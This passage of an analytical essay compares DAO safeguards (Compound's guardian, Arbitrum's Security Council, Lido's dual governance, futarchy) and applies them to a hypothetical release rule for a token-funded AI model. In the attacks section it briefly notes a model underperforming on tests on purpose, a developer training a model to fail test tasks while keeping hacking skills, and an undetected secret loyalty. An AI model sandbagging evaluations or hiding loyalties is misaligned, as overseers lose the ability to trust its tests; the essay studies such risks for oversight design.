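Here q is the probability that a dishonest delegate would have attacked on that occasion. Suppose holders begin with a 20 percent suspicion, or odds of 0.25, and believe q is 0.3. After five harmless votes, the odds are 0.25 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.042, and the suspicion has fallen to about 4 percent. A holder who thought it worth checking at 20 percent may reasonably stop checking. The delegate then has more votes and fewer people watching, and so has more to gain from an attack.

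If a dishonest delegate is patient and the true q is 0.05, the same five votes should reduce the suspicion only to about 16 percent. Holders who underestimate the delegate's patience will therefore trust too soon. In the model, dishonest delegates may work harder than honest ones at first, to build up their reputation and the treasury they mean to take. Fabi and colleagues suggest paying delegates in locked tokens, which lose value if governance fails.

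The 15 attacks are not evidence for or against this model, because the attackers were strangers and the model concerns delegates whom holders had come to trust. The model's reasoning could apply equally to the guardians that DAOs appoint to watch for attacks, since holders who trust a guardian have less reason to read proposals themselves.

### Guardians that can only cancel

After the dispute with Humpy, Compound's voters gave the community multisig, a group of signers, the power to cancel malicious proposals. According to Tally, voters must renew this power periodically. Without an expiry date, a guardian able to cancel any proposal could keep its power indefinitely by cancelling proposals to remove it.

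The expiry dates also caused gaps in protection. The guardian's power lapsed on 17 February 2025, before anyone had proposed renewing it, and lapsed again that September. In early 2026 voters extended it to 28 February 2030. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) justified the change as ensuring uninterrupted protection. The longer term makes another forgotten renewal less likely, but voters may have no reliable way to dismiss a bad guardian for four years.

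The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a DAO that manages readable names for blockchain addresses, has a similar council of eight people. ENS reports that voters created it with 1.4 million votes and no opposition. A guardian of this kind could have stopped Compound's transfer without a settlement. At Beanstalk, it would have had 24 hours to question a proposal that pointed to an empty address.

The guardian must still decide which proposals are malicious. That is easy when a proposal hides a theft, but Compound's vote was harder to judge because the bloc had disclosed the transfer and won a majority. A guardian who cancelled the transfer would have been overruling the voters because it thought the investment was bad.

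### A second chamber and a right to leave

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, divides decisions between two chambers. In the Token House, voting power depends on tokens. In the Citizens' House, set up in 2022, each member has one vote and cannot sell it. Since 2024 the Citizens' House has been able to veto upgrades that the Token House has approved, so it could block an upgrade even if the upgrade's backer had bought every token on the market. But somebody has to decide who qualifies as a citizen, which is the difficulty that originally led DAOs to count tokens, and whoever decides can shape the chamber.

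Lido protects people who use a service but have no vote in it. Its users hand over ether, Ethereum's currency, which Lido stakes on their behalf, and receive a token called stETH as a receipt. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on the rules. Under a system called dual governance, which Lido adopted in 2025, stETH holders who dislike a decision can lock their receipts in protest. Nothing happens until the protesters have locked 1 percent of all stETH. Beyond that point, decisions wait for

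5 + 40 × (R − 1) / 9 days

where R is the percentage locked, up to 10. At 5.5 percent the delay is 25 days, and at 10 percent it is 45. If the protest is still above 10 percent when the 45 days are over, LDO holders cannot carry out any decision until the protesters have withdrawn their ether.

The people exercising this power have their own money at risk and do not need a committee's agreement. The system has a short record, and its thresholds favour large holders, who can reach 1 percent without organising thousands of others. It would also have done little for Compound, because the 499,000 COMP came from the treasury, and a right to withdraw one's own deposit does not protect shared funds.

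| Defence | Attack it stops | Beanstalk, 2022 | Compound, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Votes borrowed for a moment | Would have stopped it | No effect |
| Delay after the vote | Surprise | Time to react, if anyone could cancel or leave | Gave time for the settlement |
| Guardian's veto | A bad proposal that someone recognises | Possible within the 24 hours | Could have cancelled the transfer |
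| Second chamber | A bloc that buys enough tokens | Only with time to meet | Could have refused consent |
| Users' right to delay and leave | Decisions that endanger deposits | Only with a longer delay | Little use for treasury money |

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council elected by token holders. Its power goes far beyond a veto, because any nine members acting together can replace the network's core programs immediately.

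On 20 April 2026 the council used this power to seize stolen money. Thieves had taken $292 million from a service called Kelp DAO, and about $71 million of it was in an address on Arbitrum, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council added a function to a core program that let it send a transaction from the thieves' address without their key. It moved 30,766 ether to an address from which only a further act of governance could release it, and then restored the original program.

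Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved, but several asked what would stop the council from doing the same to somebody else. One pointed out that there were no published criteria for when it could act, and that nobody had disclosed whether outside authorities took part in the decision. Another, Robby Greenfield, compared the council with the lending service Aave, which relied on slower voting and could not adjust its risk settings in time during the same crisis.

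The council has also acted in less dramatic cases. In October 2025 it repaired a software fault about two hours after the foundation alerted it. In May 2026 it fixed a flaw in the program that enforces Arbitrum's time delays, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's notice of 24 May. On 2 October it stopped developers from activating new programs of a type called Stylus because it feared AI attacks, but left existing ones running (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*). On 29 October it froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, after thieves robbed the exchange Binance.

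The council can act within hours, but returning the money takes weeks. Goverland lists a week of discussion, a week for a trial vote, three days' notice, 14 days of voting, an eight-day wait on Arbitrum, about a week to pass the message to Ethereum and three more days there, for a total of about 49 days. If enough votes arrive only in the last two days, voting is extended by up to two days, which stops a bloc from winning at the last moment while everyone else assumes the proposal has failed.

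Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for people with an unpaid judgment against North Korea, served the DAO with a notice restraining it from moving the April money. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, a US court then let the DAO go ahead with its vote on transferring the money to a wallet controlled by Aave's company, which had agreed to obey the notice.

Binance's request for its assets had 160.6 million votes in favour by 2 December, above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close two days later, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance has promised to cover the council members' legal liabilities without limit.

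According to the same report, the required number is half of the tokens delegated for voting, with a minimum of 150 million. Since the requirement was at that minimum, holders had delegated at most 300 million tokens. If the thieves had delegated their 74.6 million tokens to themselves, they would have held at least about a fifth of the voting power. The freeze therefore also kept the thieves from controlling a large bloc of votes, by giving 12 people control over who could vote.

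### Power to block and power to rewrite

Critics object that a veto council merely replaces one set of insiders with another. In *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) raises this concern about the October freeze. The seriousness of the concern depends on what the insiders can do if they turn dishonest or give in to pressure.

Compound's guardian can cancel proposals but cannot pass them or take money. At worst, its members could cancel every proposal until their term ends, or demand something in return for letting one through. That could do serious harm if the DAO needed an urgent repair. OpenAI's safety committee has similarly limited power over releases.

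Nine dishonest members of Arbitrum's council could take the assets themselves. Elections are a weak restraint on them, because a council that can rewrite core programs and act in other people's names could also change how votes are counted or freeze its opponents' tokens. The members are publicly named and within the jurisdiction of courts, so they risk prosecution, but that protection comes from outside the network. Bittensor's three keyholders have comparable power, but they are not elected and need only two signatures to use it.

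A guardian that can only cancel proposals could not have recovered the money stolen from Kelp DAO, because the thieves did not use a vote. Nor could it have repaired the flaw in Arbitrum's time delays. DAOs that want those abilities have to give someone more than a veto, but they can still divide the power. Arbitrum's council froze the stolen money and left its release to the token holders, although nothing in the code prevents the council from moving it again with the same nine signatures. ZKsync, another Ethereum network, splits emergency work between two bodies. Its guardians can cancel certain proposals, while a separate security council can lift a freeze at any time, according to OpenZeppelin (2024). An upgrade that neither body approves expires after 30 days.

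## Proposed designs that separate evidence, decision and execution

Four proposed designs separate evidence, decision and execution from the start. Compound, by contrast, added its guardian after an attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic fitted their safety bodies into companies that already had founders and investors. Three of the proposals date from 2026 and concern AI directly. The fourth, futarchy, is an older plan for government that some DAOs have begun to try.

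### Producers, verifiers and adjudicators

Srivastava and Sah require confidence in a decision to exceed a threshold set in advance, and they divide the work among three groups inside a company. Engineers and product teams produce the evidence, and staff in risk, internal audit and finance verify it. A board or committee adjudicates by setting the threshold and settling conflicts, for example over a model that is safe to run but has not been shown to be worth its cost.

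Verifiers also check calibration, meaning whether people who say they are 95 percent confident are right about 95 percent of the time. If a safety team claims 95 percent confidence but is right only 65 percent of the time, its models will pass a 90 percent threshold that they should fail.

Evidence goes out of date as users change their habits and companies retrain their models. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with the formula

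C(t) = C₀ × e^(−λt)

where C₀ is the initial confidence, t is the time since the test and λ is the rate at which the evidence ages. Suppose a board starts with 95 percent confidence and requires 90. If λ is 0.01 per week, its approval remains justified for about five weeks. If λ is 0.05, it lasts about one. Real evidence will not age so smoothly, but the point holds that an approval should expire sooner when the system changes faster.

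Srivastava and Sah have not tested the scheme on real decisions. They admit that it does not deal with manipulated evidence. They also leave reporting lines to each company, so one executive could appoint all three groups without breaking the scheme's rules.

### AgentCity

AI agents with many different owners may soon do business with one another online, and no single company will be able to inspect them all. Under the design that Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose in *AgentCity*, the agents write the working rules for each job, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts on a public blockchain, so people can read what the agents agreed to even if they cannot follow the agents' reasoning.

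A proposed rule needs five sponsors. AI agents debate it and rank the options, with one vote each and a minimum turnout of 60 percent. Software then compares the winning option with a constitution that only humans can change, and rejects the option if, for example, it exceeds the budget. Agents bid for the resulting work. Before anyone scores the result, the winning bidder must lodge a cryptographic record of what it did, so it cannot rewrite the record later. A monitor freezes suspicious work even if no human responds. Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose a deposit if the agent misbehaves.

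Giving each agent one vote lets one owner gain votes by registering many agents, a well-known problem in DAOs. The deposit makes this expensive but does not prevent it.

The humans act through an Override Panel of at least five people, which can freeze work, punish owners and amend the constitution. The panel therefore judges disputes and can change the rules it judges by. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members of a five-person panel would cost at least 80 percent of the value of the project it oversees. That would deter an attacker who could steal half of that value, but not one who could steal all of it or who would profit elsewhere from the project's failure. Ruan and Zhang also accept that the design has no defence if the panel and most of the agents turn dishonest.

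The paper reports only small pilots, with five agents and simulated contracts. The main experiment, with 200 agents, was still in progress at publication, and the paper describes its claims as hypotheses, "not measured results".

### Signed evidence for each action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a design in which an AI agent can plan as it likes but cannot carry out a high-risk action without signed evidence, or attestations, from independent sources. The design applies an arrangement from medicine, where doctors decide what a patient needs but can prescribe a controlled drug only with a valid licence and a patient record, which other people keep.

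Suppose an agent wants to deploy new software. It declares this to a central program, the hub, which returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence required. The agent then collects statements from a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. Each service includes the identifier and an expiry time in its statement and signs it with its own secret key, so the agent cannot forge a statement or reuse an old one.

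The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a written policy. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the software must have passed tests covering at least 80 percent of the code, two people must have approved it, no reviewer's comment may remain unresolved, and the scanner must have found no serious flaws. If anything is missing, the hub blocks the action. Otherwise it carries out the action and adds the decision to a log that outsiders can recheck.

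Salfeld-Nebgen has published working code but reports no trial in a company or hospital. The main weakness is that a signature proves who made a statement but not whether it is true. The policy may also be wrong, and an agent could reach a harmful goal through several steps that each have the proper evidence. Someone in the organisation still writes the policy and chooses whose signatures count, so an executive who controls both could pass the hub's checks by choosing friendly signers.

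### Futarchy

*Futarchy*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes a form of government of the same name. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting markets clearly estimated that it would raise that measure.

Suppose a parliament is considering a new tax and will score welfare from 0 to 100 five years from now. One market takes bets on that score if the tax passes, and another takes bets on it if the tax fails. Traders expect 62 with the tax and 58 without it, so the tax becomes law. The second market returns everyone's money, and the first pays out in five years according to the actual score.

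Hanson argues that people who know little will either stay out of such markets or lose their money, while anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. He notes that orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Traders in these markets mostly could not influence the events they were predicting. In futarchy the price also determines what happens, which gives people a reason to distort it.

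Optimism tried futarchy in 2025. A group of forecasters and the network's grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The grants were meant to increase the money that users deposited on Optimism's family of blockchains over 84 days. The forecasters traded with play money. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

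The forecasters and the council each chose five projects, two of which were the same. Deposits in the forecasters' five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The forecasters chose the two best performers but also the worst. They predicted total growth of about $239 million for their five projects, but the actual figure was about $31 million. Because they were betting play money, forecasters could inflate a forecast to win a favoured project its grant without any financial loss.

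Only three choices differed, so the trial is weak evidence about which method is better. One council voter complained of receiving little more than a list of names, though Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. Another critic, who was drafting the council's next charter, objected in the discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that growth in deposits was a poor measure of a grant's success. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* considers separately whether the grants caused the growth. This matters because funding a project that would have grown anyway is a poor use of a grant, even if the project is a good one to bet on.

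### Thin and manipulated markets

On MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, traders bet real money on what a DAO's token will be worth if a proposal passes and if it fails. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, the first price must exceed the second by 3 percent for the proposal to pass. By October 2026, such markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*.

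When a market is thin, meaning that little money is available for trading, a small purchase can move the price by 3 percent. Many token markets sell from a shared pool and set the price so that the number of dollars in the pool multiplied by the number of tokens stays constant. If the pool holds D dollars, raising the price by 3 percent takes a purchase of

D × (√1.03 − 1) ≈ 0.015 × D

or about $150 for a pool with $10,000 and $15,000 for a pool with $1 million. Other traders can then sell at the inflated price and push it back down.

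A trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price. According to MetaDAO's founder, quoted in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to raise the price in the "pass" market, but others traded against him and the proposal failed. This is one case, and the founder has an interest in it. The incentives are also less reassuring, because trades in the "pass" market are undone when a proposal fails. A failed manipulator therefore loses little, and the traders who stopped him earn nothing from those trades. Existing token holders have a reason to resist a bad proposal, but they have to notice it first.

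The post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders. Some of the defences need human reviewers, who would then decide which proposals reach the market.

A token's price would also be the wrong goal for an AI release, because a popular but dangerous model could raise the price while harming other people. Traders could bet on the harm itself, but a bet on a catastrophe is worth little to anyone who doubts they could collect.

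| Proposal | Who produces evidence | Who checks it | Who or what decides | Who or what executes | Who sets the rules | Built or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah | Engineers and product teams | Risk, audit and finance staff | A board or committee | Not specified | The board sets thresholds; appointments left open | Untested |
| AgentCity | Agents, through records of their work | Software, then humans in disputes | Agents, within human limits | Software | Humans | Five-agent pilots |
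| Attestation | Independent services | The hub checks signatures but not truth | A written policy | The hub | The organisation using it | Working code |
| Futarchy | Traders | Other traders | The market price | A government or smart contract | Elected representatives or token holders | Grants and DAO decisions |

### Community control of AI

Several AI companies have experimented with letting the public help set a model's values. Anthropic took part in a project in which members of the public suggested and voted on principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. OpenAI funded similar experiments, and Google DeepMind tested whether language models could write statements that people with opposing views could accept. Allen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that community governance of AI alignment has been "explored but not put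 into practice". Public opinion shifted often, the participants were not always representative, and votes on polarising issues were hard to combine. AI companies also have little commercial reason to give up control.

Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) made an early argument for token-governed AI in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*. They recalled that 4,000 Google employees petitioned against military work in 2018 and persuaded the company to give up a contract. Google's managers could reverse that decision at any time, whereas a vote in a DAO could bind them. But Clifton and colleagues warned that a hostile group could buy enough tokens to take control. They also warned that voters deciding on a dangerous discovery would first have to learn about it, so any of them could leak it. Token holders could avoid this problem by voting on the acceptable risk before there is anything dangerous to disclose.

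### A release rule for a token-funded model

Suppose token holders pay to train a language model that might help criminals break into computer networks. The release rule in this example is invented and borrows from the proposals above.

Before training starts, the token holders vote on a budget and an acceptable risk. They decide that the model may succeed at no more than 3 percent of realistic hacking tasks. A public agency has set a ceiling of 5 percent that no vote can exceed, because the victims of an attack may own no tokens. The holders also pay the full cost of testing into a locked fund.

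When the model is ready, a lottery assigns evaluators from an accredited list, and the fund pays them a flat fee. They record the model's fingerprint and test the model on 300 tasks. A separate confirming body then repeats 60 of the tasks, chosen at random and in secret, and looks for dangers that the evaluators left out. Three outside organisations with different interests each appoint one member of the confirming body for a fixed term. An independent hosting company stores the model and can open it to customers only after the evaluators and the confirming body have each signed with their own digital key. Each signature refers to the recorded fingerprint and expires after a month.

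A test of 300 tasks can only estimate the model's true success rate. If that rate is exactly at the 3 percent limit and each task is independent, a rule that allowed nine successes would pass the model about 59 percent of the time. Allowing only three reduces that chance to about 2 percent. However, the stricter rule would fail a model with a true rate of 1 percent about 35 percent of the time, and that model would then need a longer test. If a developer could take the test ten times, the 2 percent chance would grow to 18 percent, so the rule allows only one retest and requires every result to be published.

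Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that a developer cannot govern itself any more than a football team can referee its own match, and that an outside judge needs access to the running system. This supports placing the confirming body outside the company. The football comparison is too strong, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, but voluntary restraint still leaves a company free to continue.

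### Four attacks on the rule

The model completes 12 of the 300 tasks and fails. A bloc that has bought or borrowed a majority of the tokens then votes to raise the limit to 10 percent. That is above the agency's ceiling of 5 percent, and even a permitted increase would not help this model, because the rule fixes the limit when training starts. The bloc also cannot cut off the evaluators' money, which is already in the locked fund. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) points to concentrated voting power even in formally open DAOs, so such a bloc is plausible. If it had held its majority before training started, it could have set the limit at 5 percent.

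Colluding evaluators might instead report three completed tasks and hide the other nine. If the confirming body repeats 60 randomly chosen tasks, it has about an 87 percent chance of exposing them by retesting at least one of the nine, assuming that the model succeeds again. But if the confirming body joins the plot, the two groups hold both keys and the attack succeeds. Separate appointers and the lottery make this collusion less likely. Neither safeguard would help if the model did badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could when instructed.

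Next, the project's founder announces that criminals are attacking hospitals and that only the new model can find the flaws in time. This rule has no emergency route to a public release, because Beanstalk's attacker used the emergency route there. Instead, the holders of the two keys may together let named security teams use the model for seven days on the hosting company's servers. A false alarm therefore gains the founder very little.

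The founder has a better option, because the founder's own staff trained the model and one of them may have kept a copy before the model went to the hosting company. This attack succeeds because nothing in the rule prevents the founder from publishing that copy, or from training a second model and never declaring it. To stop it, the hosting company would have to control the computers from the first day of training and keep the founder's staff from taking the model away. The holders could also demand a deposit from the founder and confiscate it after a violation, much as Allen and colleagues suggest for developers who cannot prove that they followed a vote. But a valuable model could easily be worth more than the deposit. A secret loyalty to the founder might also go undetected, since 300 hacking tasks would not test for it.

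### Whose values set the limit

The 3 percent limit is a value judgement, and so is the choice between allowing three completed tasks and allowing nine. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises the same concern about futarchy, where a few people may frame the question and the values within it even if a DAO approves them in a routine vote. An official measure also gives people a reason to manipulate it. Rethink Priorities' *Issues with futarchy* warns of corruption and of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. A developer could train a model to fail the kinds of hacking task in the test but keep its other hacking skills.

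Fixing the limit early lets outsiders dispute it before anyone knows whom it will favour. That does not justify letting token holders set it, since they profit from a release and may suffer none of the harm. The agency's ceiling is meant to correct this, and it gives the most important value judgement to a body the holders did not choose. Using tasks the developer has never seen would make the measure harder to game.

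### Who answers for a bad release

If an approved model later helps someone attack a hospital, everyone involved has an excuse, because the holders only set a limit, the evaluators only ran the assigned tests, and the confirming body only repeated some of them. A similar problem arose with the 737 MAX, whose certification nobody at the FAA oversaw as a whole. Srivastava and Sah describe the same problem in ordinary companies, where several teams monitor one AI system and none sees all the evidence.

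Giving one executive all the duties would not necessarily make anyone more accountable, because an executive who controls the records can hide a mistake. With signed evidence, investigators can at least find out who vouched for what, and they can use AgentCity's register of owners to identify whom to penalise. But signatures cannot identify the person responsible for a test that nobody thought to run. The release rule should therefore require one named member of the confirming body to certify that the evidence as a whole covers the main dangers. That person would probably refuse too often, because they would be blamed far more for a bad release than for a needless delay.

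### Urgent fixes and easier stopping

A company that discovers a flaw exposing its customers' private messages cannot wait weeks for a lottery and a new round of tests. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that collecting signatures causes delay and may not be worth it for routine work. DAOs face the same trade-off. Arbitrum's council can repair a fault within hours only because its members can skip the vote.

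Much of the problem goes away if stopping is easier than releasing. Either keyholder, or the hosting company, could withdraw a model immediately and return customers to the last approved version, while a new release would still need both keys. Suppose a two-week pause costs c and an unsafe release would cause damage H. If the pause would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger p satisfies

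p > c / H

If pausing costs $20 million and the possible damage is $2 billion, a 1 percent chance of danger is enough to justify stopping. Requiring two signatures to pause would then make little sense. The gap between cost and damage matters even more for a downloadable model, since nobody can recall the copies.

The power to stop can also do harm. A keyholder might take a bribe from a competitor or demand a favour in return for lifting the pause. A hospital may also depend on an ability that the older version lacks. The keyholder should therefore publish reasons for each stop, and the stop should lapse after 14 days unless the other keyholder agrees to extend it. Nobody should be able to start another 14-day stop by citing the same evidence.

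For urgent repairs, the rules could let the company restrict what the model does for 72 hours without prior approval, such as by making it refuse requests that expose private messages. These restrictions would still need a public log because they can be misused, as with the February 2025 edit that shielded Musk from criticism. A repair that gives the model new abilities would have to wait for both keys. In a real emergency, people could die during that wait, and the case for accepting it depends on how often people would claim false emergencies.
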